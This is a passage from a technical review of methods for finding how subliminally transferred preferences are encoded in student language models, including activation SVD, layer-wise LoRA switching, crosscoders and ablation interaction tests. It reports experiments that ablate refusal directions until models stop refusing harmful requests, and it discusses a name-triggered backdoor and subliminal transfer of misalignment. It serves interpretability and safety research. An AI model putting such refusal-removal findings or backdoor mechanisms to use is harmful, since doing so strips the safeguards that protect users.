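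The same theory predicts that varied inputs transfer a trait better, because they engage more of the shared layers. In a separate experiment with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, students named cats in 90.8% of answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after training on replies to random words, and 34.3% after training on medical answers. But the medical answers covered only 30 questions, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

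### How far these results apply to transferred biases

The gender results are about information a classifier can extract from representations of words, so they provide little evidence about what drives a student's answers. They are more relevant to auditing, because a student could pass a linear test after researchers remove one direction and still carry the bias in another form.

Refusal differs from a transferred bias because developers train it deliberately and it is strong enough to ablate in small tests, so there is no reason to expect a five-dimensional cone for a preference that a student picked up from number lists. The choice of examples still matters, though, and the "cat" vector in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* may have failed to match the prompted students for the same reason that directions for individual kinds of refusal failed on the mixed set.

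Emergent misalignment is the closest comparison, particularly for students of misaligned teachers. It is a reason to check whether several layers contribute to a common direction before assuming that there are several directions. The layers involved may differ, since the shared heads are in the middle of the network while animal preferences depend on early layers. Nadaf's persona directions also existed before the harmful fine-tuning. A model may have no comparable direction for an arbitrary preference such as answering C, and training might then build that preference differently.

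Li, Ying and colleagues studied a preference that was transferred, but their masked students had direct access to the teacher's hidden state. An ordinary student receives only the teacher's text, so the results for small *k* do not show how much of the signal remains in it.

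## Which methods can find a distributed or layer-specific encoding?

An experiment that changes one direction at one layer cannot show whether a trait uses several directions. Methods that can show this usually start from the activations of the student and the reference model on identical text. Some find the directions that changed most during training, while others find those that most affect the answer, and these two sets of directions can be quite different.

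### Splitting the activation change into directions

For each prompt *x*ᵢ, let

*δ*ᵢ = *h*ₛ(*x*ᵢ) − *h*ᵣ(*x*ᵢ)

be the difference between the student's and the reference model's activations at one layer. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction *u*₁ that contains the largest share of the differences' total squared length. It then finds the direction *u*₂, at right angles to *u*₁, that contains the largest share of what is left, and so on. Suppose four prompts give the differences (3, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Then *u*₁ is (1, 0), with 95% of the total, and *u*₂ is (0, 1), with 5%. The average difference is (3, 0), so a steering vector built from it would miss the second direction entirely, even if that direction controlled the answers.

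The researcher then resets the student's projections on the first *k* directions to the reference model's values, and plots how much of the behaviour disappears as *k* grows. This curve can reveal a trait that shifts activations in different directions on different prompts.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, drew such curves for refusal, comparing three chat models with the base models from which their developers had trained them. On 200 harmful requests, 12 to 17 directions contained 95% of the change. After Nakamura subtracted the average change, the remainder needed 76 to 80 directions, so most of the change lay along the average. Nakamura then removed the first *k* directions in a band of middle layers and counted refusals of 100 other harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B, removing one direction ended almost all refusals. The other two models needed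 many more:

| Directions removed | Qwen2.5-7B refusals | Llama 3.1 8B refusals | Llama 3.1 8B, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 3% | 95% |

The Llama results show that the largest directions are not always the most important. Removing the second direction alone had no visible effect, and removing five directions left more refusals than removing three. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that the largest direction of change in ordinary fine-tuning points mostly towards features incidental to the task. Across its three tasks, this direction accounted for 68–79% of the variation at layer 7 but only 17–33% at layer 22. A spread-out change in late layers is therefore not evidence that the trait itself is spread out.

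The number of directions is also a poor guide to how hard a behaviour is to remove. Nakamura trained small networks with 128 hidden units to obey a safety rule. In each of two groups, the change was spread over roughly 40% of the dimensions. One group still obeyed the rule after losing 80 directions, while the other obeyed it in only 10% of cases after losing 40.

Researchers often run a chat model with its conversation markers and the base model on plain text. Nakamura found that this mismatch inflated the apparent number of directions by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Matching the format corrected the number, but the largest direction still did not resemble the known refusal direction (cosines of 0.18 to 0.39). Subtracting the average change on harmless requests raised the cosines to between 0.50 and 0.86. For a subliminal student, the equivalent step is to subtract the average change in a control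 student, which removes the effects that any training on numbers would have.

### Learned subspaces and dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search chooses directions by their effect on the output. The researcher runs a model on two inputs and replaces the first run's component in some subspace with the second run's. Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace until the output changes as if one property had been swapped. For a student model, the second run could use the reference model on the same prompt, and the subspace could be adjusted until the swap removes the preference. This method can find a direction that strongly affects the output even though activations change very little along it. SVD would rank such a direction near the bottom.

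The search may find an edit that changes the output through a pathway the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. The third copies the input and passes it on. The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so an input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

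Swapping the component along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) from the second run into the first adds (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. The swap works perfectly, although neither of the first two units contributes to the output in normal operation. It switches on the dormant unit using variation in the disconnected one.

The same thing could happen when a researcher resets a student. Suppose fine-tuning moved the activations by (4, 0). The first coordinate only affects formatting, while the second normally stays constant but can suppress the word "owl". Resetting along (1/√2, 1/√2) subtracts (2, 2), which pushes the second coordinate to −2 and stops the owl answers. The researcher might conclude that this direction carries the preference, when the preference is actually somewhere else. A check for unusually large edits would not catch the error, because the edit is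 shorter than the original shift.

Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeats the swap. If most of the effect survives, the direction is more likely to be genuine. In the three-unit network, the effect vanishes because only the dormant unit is left, and it is zero in both runs. The second check compares how much ordinary activations vary along the two parts of the direction, since they vary very little along a dormant part.

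It also helps to compare a direction's effect with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from Makelov and colleagues, in which a model chooses between two names. Intervening on their illusory direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole block's output raised it by 8%. The comparison is not decisive, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than the whole swap. Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

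Wollschläger and colleagues' work on refusal cones shows that gradient descent can find effective directions that averaging misses. None of the subliminal learning studies discussed so far has used a learned swap between the student and reference models.

### A separate vector for every layer

A system prompt changes the activations at every layer, so one vector may be too simple a model of what the student learns. To recover vectors from number lists in *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt let training choose the first and last layers of the range, but they added the same vector at every layer in that range. This worked for steered teachers but failed for prompted ones.

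Zhao and Zhong froze Qwen2.5-7B and trained a separate vector for each of its 28 layers, 100,352 numbers in total. They trained the vectors together to make the model give one particular answer, such as "emerald". They then calculated the cosine between these vectors and the changes that a trait prompt makes while the model prepares to write numbers, leaving out the last layer. Across their 12 settings, the cosine's correlation with actual transfer ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 and was usually a little lower than their steering score's correlation.

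These vectors could in principle reveal a trait that needs a different push at each layer. But Zhao and Zhong trained them on the same ten questions they used to measure transfer, and a correlation does not show that any student uses such vectors. A more direct test would be to train one vector per layer on a prompted teacher's lists, without any questions about the trait, and then ask the model for its favourite animal. If these vectors produced the preference and a single vector shared by all layers did not, the differences between layers would matter. Vectors trained on neutral lists would be the control.

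A researcher could also add the student's own average change at every layer, but this overshoots because each measured change includes the contributions of earlier layers. If three layers each contribute 1 unit along some direction, the measured changes are 1, 2 and 3, and adding them all to the reference model gives a total of 6 instead of 3. Adding only what each layer itself contributes avoids this.

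### Switching the update on and off by layer

With LoRA, a researcher can give each layer *ℓ* a switch *s*:

*W* = *W*₀ + *s*(*ℓ*) × (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *s*(*ℓ*) is 1 to keep the layer's correction and 0 to remove it. Madl's swap of body and output head is the coarsest version of this method, with only two parts. Nief and colleagues used finer divisions when they traced most of a preference to the feed-forward blocks in the first half of Qwen2.5-7B.

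Corrections that can be switched on or off in each of 28 layers have about 268 million combinations, so researchers usually test single layers or ranges of adjacent layers. These tests can mislead in the same way as tests of one direction at a time, because the corrections in two layers may work only together, or either may be enough alone. The tests are therefore worth running twice, once adding corrections to the reference model and once removing them from the student.

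Switching shows which weights have to change, but the change may affect the answer only much later in the network. The location of the change also depends on which weights training can update. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the vectors that enter the first layer. The preferences transferred more strongly than with ordinary LoRA, even in two Llama 3 models that otherwise hardly changed. A preference for an animal therefore has no single natural place in the weights. These students would also make a good test for layer-by-layer methods, because the researcher knows in advance that the whole change enters at the input.

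### Dictionaries shared by two models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. It represents their activations on the same text as a sum of a few shared features, each with one vector per model. If a feature's vector is large in the student and almost zero in the reference model, fine-tuning may have added the feature. A crosscoder could split a distributed trait into several features that are active on different prompts, and a researcher could steer with each of them.

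Training a crosscoder takes a lot of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison, drawn from web pages and chat conversations. The activations came only from the middle layers, so a similar setup could miss a trait that acts in early layers.

Small changes are a more serious problem. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and it is trained to reproduce the activations accurately. If the student's change makes up 0.1% of an activation's squared length, a feature for that change can reduce the error by at most that amount, and a feature that both models share will often reduce it more. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), this is why standard crosscoders rarely select the features that narrow fine-tuning adds.

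*Delta-Crosscoder* reserves some features for what the two models share and others for what differs. An additional loss trains the second group to reproduce the difference in activations on pairs of texts chosen to reveal it. The paper reports that this reliably finds changes that are small in the activations but have a large effect on behaviour. A subliminal preference fits that description well, though contrasting texts are harder to choose when the trait is unknown.

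### Decomposing the weights

The test by Feng and colleagues also uses SVD, keeping only the largest rank-1 terms of each matrix's weight change. The table adds students with higher LoRA ranks and students that had picked up a preference for Catholicism from a teacher's filtered prose answers.

| Student | Complete change | Largest term | Two largest | Eight largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl, rank 64 | 96% | 59% | 73% | 94% |
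| Owl, rank 128 | 92% | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Owl, rank 256 | 96% | 28% | 80% | 96% |
| Catholicism, rank 8 | 54% | 8% | 29% | 54% |
| Catholicism, rank 128 | 38% | 3% | 10% | 32% |

Dropping terms also makes the whole change smaller. When Feng and colleagues scaled the largest term of the rank-256 owl student up to the size of the whole change, owl answers rose from 28% to 96%. The missing terms had apparently strengthened the same effect. For the rank-128 Catholicism student, the same scaling raised the result only from 3% to 14%, while the two largest terms together reached 35%. This preference seems to need at least two terms in some matrices, although each result comes from a single training run.

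The method always keeps a term in every matrix, so it cannot show how many layers are involved. It can also count terms that are unnecessary for the trait. When Feng and colleagues trained a rank-256 student with an L2 penalty, its largest terms contained 83% of the squared size of the change and all of the preference. The number of terms therefore depends partly on the training method.

Training students at different ranks gives another estimate of how many terms a trait needs. Feng and colleagues first tried this with the small digit classifier. When they restricted the teacher's weight change to a certain rank, students improved as their own rank increased to about that level, then stopped improving. In a language model, the French backdoor transferred less at ranks 1 and 2 than at ranks 3 to 8. This agrees with the finding that the teacher's rule needs about three terms, but there was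 only one teacher, so its LoRA rank of 8 might also have affected the result.

### Detecting a trait without locating it

Some methods can reveal that a student or its training data carries a trait without showing where the trait is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* explains that Minder and colleagues (2026) found readable traces of narrow fine-tuning in a model's activations. They compared a model before and after subliminal training, and brought out the new behaviour by steering with the difference or by applying the unembedding to it. Hadley and Gultepe found that applying the unembedding worked for students of steered teachers but mostly failed for students of prompted teachers, and they note that earlier studies each covered only one of these kinds. Gradients on the training data also worked only for steered teachers, and only because the researchers had a list of candidate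 animals to compare.

Text optimisation works on data from prompted teachers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts start from the fact that no system prompt predicts a teacher's text better, on average, than the one that produced it, provided that nobody has filtered the text. They therefore search for a prompt that makes the number lists as probable as possible. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

1. Freeze the reference model, put 128 trainable vectors in the place of the system prompt, and train them to predict the lists.
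2. With these vectors in place, ask the model to repeat its system prompt.
3. Build the reply one sentence at a time. In each round, the model proposes 64 continuations, and SALVE keeps the four that best predict a sample of the lists.

In 20 runs on lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the recovered prompts named the right animal. Methods that searched for words directly, without first training vectors, never recovered a prompt that named the right animal. With the recovered prompts as system prompts, Qwen2.5-7B named the animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% with the original prompts.

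The recovered prompts also explained much of the data, closing 76% of the gap in average loss per token between no system prompt (0.523) and the original prompt (0.410), with a loss of 0.437. In Blank and colleagues' experiment with a cat-loving teacher, adding the teacher vector closed 32% of the corresponding gap. The datasets and baselines differ, but the comparison suggests that one vector misses much of what a prompted teacher's numbers contain.

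SALVE examines only the data and the reference model, not the student. It recovered the right animal even from data that hardly changed the students, so a positive result shows only what a student could have learned. The recovered text can also contain made-up details. One prompt, recovered from data selected to make a model sycophantic, included the line "I'm very judgmental about carbs."

### A protocol for a prompted student

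Consider a Qwen2.5-7B student that has learned to love cats from a prompted teacher's numbers. As in one of Blank and colleagues' sets of runs, let the share of cat answers rise from 2.0% to 67.7%, or 4.6 in log-odds. A researcher could look for the encoding as follows:

1. Train several such students on separately generated lists, and as many control students on neutral lists. Use the same system prompt and conversation format in training and testing.
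2. Run each student and the reference model on 1,024 number prompts. At each layer, collect the activation differences at every prompt token and subtract the average difference in the control students.
3. Apply SVD to the differences at each layer without centring them, so that the average change still counts. Tokens that training did not affect contribute almost nothing to the squared length, so they dilute the result much less than they would dilute an average.
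4. Ask the student for its favourite animal while resetting its projections on the first *k* directions at one layer, at all prompt tokens. Try *k* = 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 at every layer.
5. Reset the whole activation at the same layer, to find the most that any subspace there could remove.

The result for each *k* is the share of the log-odds shift that the reset removes:

*R*(*k*) = (log-odds in the student − log-odds after the reset) ÷ (log-odds in the student − log-odds in the reference model)

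The researcher should use half of the animal questions to choose the layer and report *R*(*k*) for the other half. If the subspace were computed from the same 50 questions used to test it, 50 directions would contain every difference exactly at any one token, so the reset would look perfect even if it failed on every new question.

One control is a random subspace of equal size. Ten random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions contain on average only 0.28% of the shift's squared length, so this control is easy to beat. A stricter control draws the ten directions at random from the space spanned by the 50 largest, and they contain about a fifth of the squared length that those 50 contain.

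**The control student.** The researcher builds a subspace of the same size from the control student's differences and resets it in the cat student. If this removes as much of the preference as resetting the cat subspace does, the effect comes from training on numbers in general. Resetting the cat subspace in the control student shows whether the edit disturbs answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the preference.

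The next table gives the expected *R*(*k*) for a reset after layer 14 of 28, assuming effects on the log-odds add up. In the second row, training moves different prompts along different directions from a set of ten equally important ones. If it moved every prompt along the same combination of the ten, one direction would be enough.

| Encoding | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
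| One direction, complete by layer 14 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten directions, complete by layer 14 | 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| One direction, with equal contributions from all 28 layers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Complete by layer 14, random subspace | 0.03% | 0.14% | 0.28% | (none) |
| Equal contributions from all 28 layers, random subspace | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.14% | (none) |

A low value at *k* = 1 would count against a single direction if resetting the whole activation removed nearly all of the preference and the procedure had also succeeded on a comparable student of a steered teacher. Even then, the largest direction may not be the most important one, so the researcher should train a single direction to remove the preference. If that direction works on held-out questions and passes the checks for dormant pathways, the result refutes the claim that the trait needs ten directions.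 If it fails and the curve rises steadily to *k* = 10, ten directions become a plausible explanation. A curve that stays flat and then drops suddenly could mean that some directions back up others, so the researcher would need to test them separately and together.

If the trait is spread evenly over the layers, resetting the whole activation after layer 7 should remove 25% of the shift, with 50% removed after layer 14 and 75% after layer 21. Switching on only the first seven layers' LoRA corrections in the reference model should produce about a quarter of the shift. The share of answers showing the trait would then rise from 2% to only about 6%, which a researcher could easily dismiss as a failure. A large jump at one layer, or an early-layer reset that removes almost all of the shift, would refute the even spread.

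A method's success in a late layer is weak evidence about how earlier layers carry a bias, because every bias in the next token must lie along a known direction by the end of the model. In one experiment with paraphrased text, Blank and colleagues reset the student's vector only at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. This removed much of a preference for tigers, but the preference could have reached that layer in many ways.

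For cat-loving Qwen students, Blank and colleagues have in effect measured the first point on the curve, where a single direction accounts for roughly 30% or more of the log-odds shift. That is too large a share if ten directions mattered equally, but it would fit one strong direction with several weaker ones. Their reset acted in every layer, so it does not show whether the effect comes from one layer or many. Nobody has published the first point for Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students in Gemma and Llama, where one vector seems least likely to be enough.

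## How can interactions between weak directions be tested?

The basic experiment is a two-by-two ablation. A researcher picks two directions at one layer of the student and measures the behaviour *f* four times: with neither direction removed, with only the first removed, with only the second removed, and with both removed. The interaction is

*I* = *f*(both) − *f*(first) − *f*(second) + *f*(neither)

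where the brackets name the directions removed. If *I* is zero, removing one direction has the same effect whether or not the other is still there.

Suppose training has raised the log-odds of "owl" by 4.6, and ablating both directions eliminates the entire increase. The table shows how much of the increase remains after each ablation in three hypothetical students.

| How the directions combine | Neither removed | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | *I* |
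|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| The preference needs both | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4.6 |
| Each backs up the other | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | −4.6 |

Removing one direction at a time gives the wrong answer for the last two students. If the preference needs both directions, removing either one eliminates it. Each direction then seems to account for the whole preference, and a researcher who stops after the first will report a single mechanism. If either direction is enough on its own, removing just one leaves the preference in place, so both seem irrelevant.

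Adding directions to the reference model leads to the opposite mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, which correspond to parts that are all needed together, parts that back each other up, and parts whose effects simply add. It proves that removing parts from a normal run and restoring parts to a corrupted run both find complete ADDER gates, but only removal finds complete AND gates and only restoration finds complete OR gates.

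Running both tests can therefore separate the three cases, because a direction that needs a partner has an effect only when removed, and one with a backup has an effect only when added. For 50 directions, this takes only 100 tests. However, the two tests must be equally sensitive, or an ordinary additive direction may show an effect in only one of them.

### Why interactions are hard to measure

Testing every pair of directions takes a lot of compute. Fifty directions form 1,225 pairs, and at the 5% significance level about 61 of them would seem to interact by chance even if none did.

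An interaction is also harder to estimate than a main effect. With *n* independent answers per condition and a standard deviation of *σ*, *I* combines four averages and has a standard error of 2*σ*/√*n*. The main effect of one direction, averaged over the runs with and without the other, has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as much data as detecting a main effect of the same size. For an answer that occurs about 25% of the time, detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points takes about 590 answers per condition, or 1,830 after a Bonferroni correction for testing 1,225 pairs. Testing all the pairs would take about 2.3 million answers.

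The result also depends on the scale. Suppose "owl" appears in 2% of the reference model's answers. In percentages, the additive student in the table has values of 67%, 17%, 17% and 2%, which gives an interaction of 35 points. In log-odds, the interaction is zero, so the 35 points come from the function that turns scores into probabilities.

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026), a paper on information theory, has a more extreme example. An output has log-odds *β*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5), where each *x* is 1 if its input is present and 0 otherwise. If *β* is 10, the output appears 99.3% of the time with both inputs and 0.7% of the time with only one. The inputs' effects on the log-odds are additive, even though these probabilities make it look as if the output needs both inputs together.

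Log-odds are usually the better scale here, because contributions to the final activation add up in log-odds but not in percentages. They are best calculated from the model's probabilities on each prompt, since random errors in the answers can create an interaction. If an output appears only when both inputs are present, but a random error reverses it 10% of the time, the log-odds are 2.2 with both inputs and −2.2 otherwise, so *I* is 4.4.

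Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network depends on the product of how far each one moves, and on the curvature of the later layers' response. By the same reasoning, if two directions each shrink to a tenth of their size, their separate effects fall to about a tenth, but their interaction falls to about a hundredth. Two weak directions should therefore interact very little, unless they lie close to a threshold in a later layer. A weak direction could still interact noticeably with a strong one, such as a feature of the prompt.

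Experiments in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads by the effect of removing each one and by the effect of restoring it. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the paired prompts differed by a single word, and at about 0.51 on two tasks with larger differences. Fine-tuning on number lists may be closer to the single-word case, though it changes the weights as well as the activations.

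### Backups and self-repair

A single layer can hold a backup copy of information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a layer that stores a value *y* in two coordinates, as (*y*, *y*). If a probe uses the first coordinate, removing it leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second. In small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In two pretrained models, removing the whole readable subspace removed 71% and 89% of the models' accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size removed less than 3%. Refitting the probe after an ablation is therefore a way to check whether the information is gone, and it takes little compute.

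Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on another prompt. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes offset about 70% of the drop in that logit.

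*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair after removing single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output usually reduces the residual stream's norm, so this step scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

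*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that the compensating parts already push against the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal merely releases this push. The team studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect, and weakened this signal in steps instead of deleting it. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them by opposing the signal. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths well (*R*² of 0.65 to 0.91), and normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The evidence for a proportional response is good in this task, but they chose directions that write words related to truth or falsity, so other behaviours may differ.

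A later direction that responds proportionally to an earlier one can look like a backup in a two-by-two test. Suppose the first direction adds 2 to the log-odds, and the second, in a later layer, adds 1 minus half of the first's contribution, so it adds 0 in the intact model. The total is 2 with neither removed, 1 without the first, 2 without the second and 0 without both, so the interaction *I* is −1 even though every step is linear. This problem does not arise if both directions are at the same layer, because the interaction would be zero if the network after that layer were linear.

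The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, in the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads that copy the name lowers Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

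Gong and colleagues look for such backups by removing the main heads, then measuring how much the effect of every other head grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. On a wider range of tasks, the scores agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (an average rank correlation of 0.12). A researcher could apply the same idea to a subliminal student by removing its strongest direction and retesting the other 49, which avoids testing all 1,225 pairs.

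Some supposed backup heads don't act as backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads most similar to the main heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. Another worked against the correct answer in the intact model and supported it once the main heads were removed, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' account better.

Self-repair may have affected the results of Blank and colleagues. They reset Qwen students' projection on one vector in every layer, which stopped later layers from rebuilding that direction but not from compensating along others. Some of the remaining preference for cats could therefore be a response to the ablation.

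### Probes that multiply features

A linear probe cannot read a trait that depends only on the product of two features. A quadratic probe can, because its score also includes products of the activation's entries:

score = *b* + *w* · *h* + *h*ᵀ*Wh*

Polynomial probes add products of three or more entries. An activation with 3,584 entries has 6.4 million different products of two entries, so researchers usually restrict the rank of *W*.

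*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes on about 70,000 prompts to detect harmful requests. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are lower when a probe misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones.

| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.57 |
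| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe gained between 0.04 and 1.35 points over the linear one, and the quadratic probe did worse than the linear one in Qwen3. Other non-linear probes have also brought little benefit. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a small neural network judged the truth of medical answers with an AUC only 0.037 higher than a linear probe's. For essay scoring, *Activations as Features* (2025) reports that linear probes did better than non-linear ones. These tasks may not depend much on interactions.

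*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested a concept that depends on an interaction, the combination of a subject's and a verb's grammatical number. It used linear probes to read the two words separately, then gave a classifier the products of the probes' scores. This worked better than a quadratic probe on the raw activations. A researcher could do the same with a student's projections on ten candidate directions, which have only 45 pairwise products.

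A flexible probe may learn the task itself. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that a multilayer probe can compute its target from the activations even if the model does not. For example, if a model represents two features but never multiplies them, a quadratic probe can still compute their product perfectly.

A common check is the random-label control, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its accuracy may come from memorisation. In their part-of-speech tests, linear and quadratic probes were more selective than multilayer ones with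 similar accuracy.

The random labels should preserve any shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations at the same position in the text, so that recognising the position could not explain why probes did better on real labels than on random ones. The probes' AUC was still higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. The equivalent for a subliminal student would be to shuffle labels within each prompt type.

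Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. The random-label control also does not detect a probe that has learned to multiply two real features, because that rule works on new examples, unlike memorised labels. To find out whether the model uses the product, a researcher has to intervene on both features.

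### Adding two steering vectors

The two-by-two design also works with steering. The researcher runs the reference model with neither vector, with each vector alone, and with both, then applies the same formula.

Overlap between vectors is easy to mistake for an interaction. In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45 at one layer, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. If each vector has length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation by 0.55 along each vector, while adding the second pair moves it by 1.46. This difference comes from ordinary addition, and the formula accounts for it because the run with one vector alone already includes that vector's effect along the other.

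One of the four methods of combining vectors in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) subtracts from the second vector its component along the first, so that the two no longer overlap. Later layers could still respond differently to the pair than to either vector alone.

There is little direct evidence on whether the behavioural effects of steering vectors add up. The closest result comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who experimented on models with two main neurons. Weakening both neurons changed the later directions more than weakening either one, and for small changes the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. They suggest that when only one neuron is held fixed, the other still carries part of the signal.

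### Attributing an effect to groups of directions

Shapley values are one way to divide an effect among many features. Each feature's value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the features could be added. These values do not show how features combine. For example, each direction would have a Shapley value of 2.3 for all three students in the first table.

Other methods attribute effects to groups, but they used to be limited to about 20 features. *SPEX* (2025) can handle around 1,000, according to *ProxySPEX* (2025), because it assumes that only a few interactions matter. It fits a simplified model of the output to runs with different combinations of inputs, instead of testing every group. Both methods have been applied to inputs such as words or parts of an image, but the same approach could work for directions.

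For example, each run could reset a random half of the 50 directions. For every pair, about a quarter of the runs would then reset both directions, a quarter neither, and a quarter each one alone, so about 7,300 answers could replace the 2.3 million needed to test each pair separately. However, this measures a pair's average interaction over many settings of the other directions. If three directions can substitute for each other, two of them interact only in runs that reset the third. If the trait depends on many directions together, the trait will almost never appear in these runs.

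Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) show in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single interaction score does not distinguish between features that contribute separately, duplicate each other or work only together. For example, if two directions duplicate each other on half of the prompts and work only together on the other half, their average interaction can be zero.

The word "redundancy" is also confusing, because papers use it for opposite results. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) uses it for transformers trained to sort, in which removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Part of that gap is expected, because the joint test removes more components. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for 20 pairs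 of features in a biological model, in which removing both features always had less effect than the sum of the separate removals. Comparing the four measurements is therefore safer than comparing the labels.

### Is there an example in subliminal learning?

No published study appears to have shown that an interaction between directions carries a subliminally transferred bias. Zhao and Zhong study how traits interact during training. They cite both Kitkana and Arora, and Liu and colleagues, for work on how weak trait signals accumulate and interact. Kitkana and Arora measured gradient alignment, and Liu and colleagues tracked a single trait coordinate. Neither experiment compared the joint effect of two directions in a trained student with their separate effects.

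Blank and colleagues both added and reset the student vector in their experiments with a fine-tuned teacher. This allows a rough two-by-two test of how that vector interacts with everything else that fine-tuning changed. The interaction is between about −0.5 and +0.6 in log-odds, depending on how much the reset removed. That range is compatible with both being needed for the bias, with either one compensating for the loss of the other, or with no interaction.

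The closest example is the French backdoor in *Beyond Owls*, where the teacher's steering vector interacts with a female name in the prompt. To test whether the student relies on the same interaction, a researcher could reset the student's average change and remove the direction that represents female names, first separately and then together. If the backdoor needs both the average change and the name direction, either ablation alone should stop the French answers.
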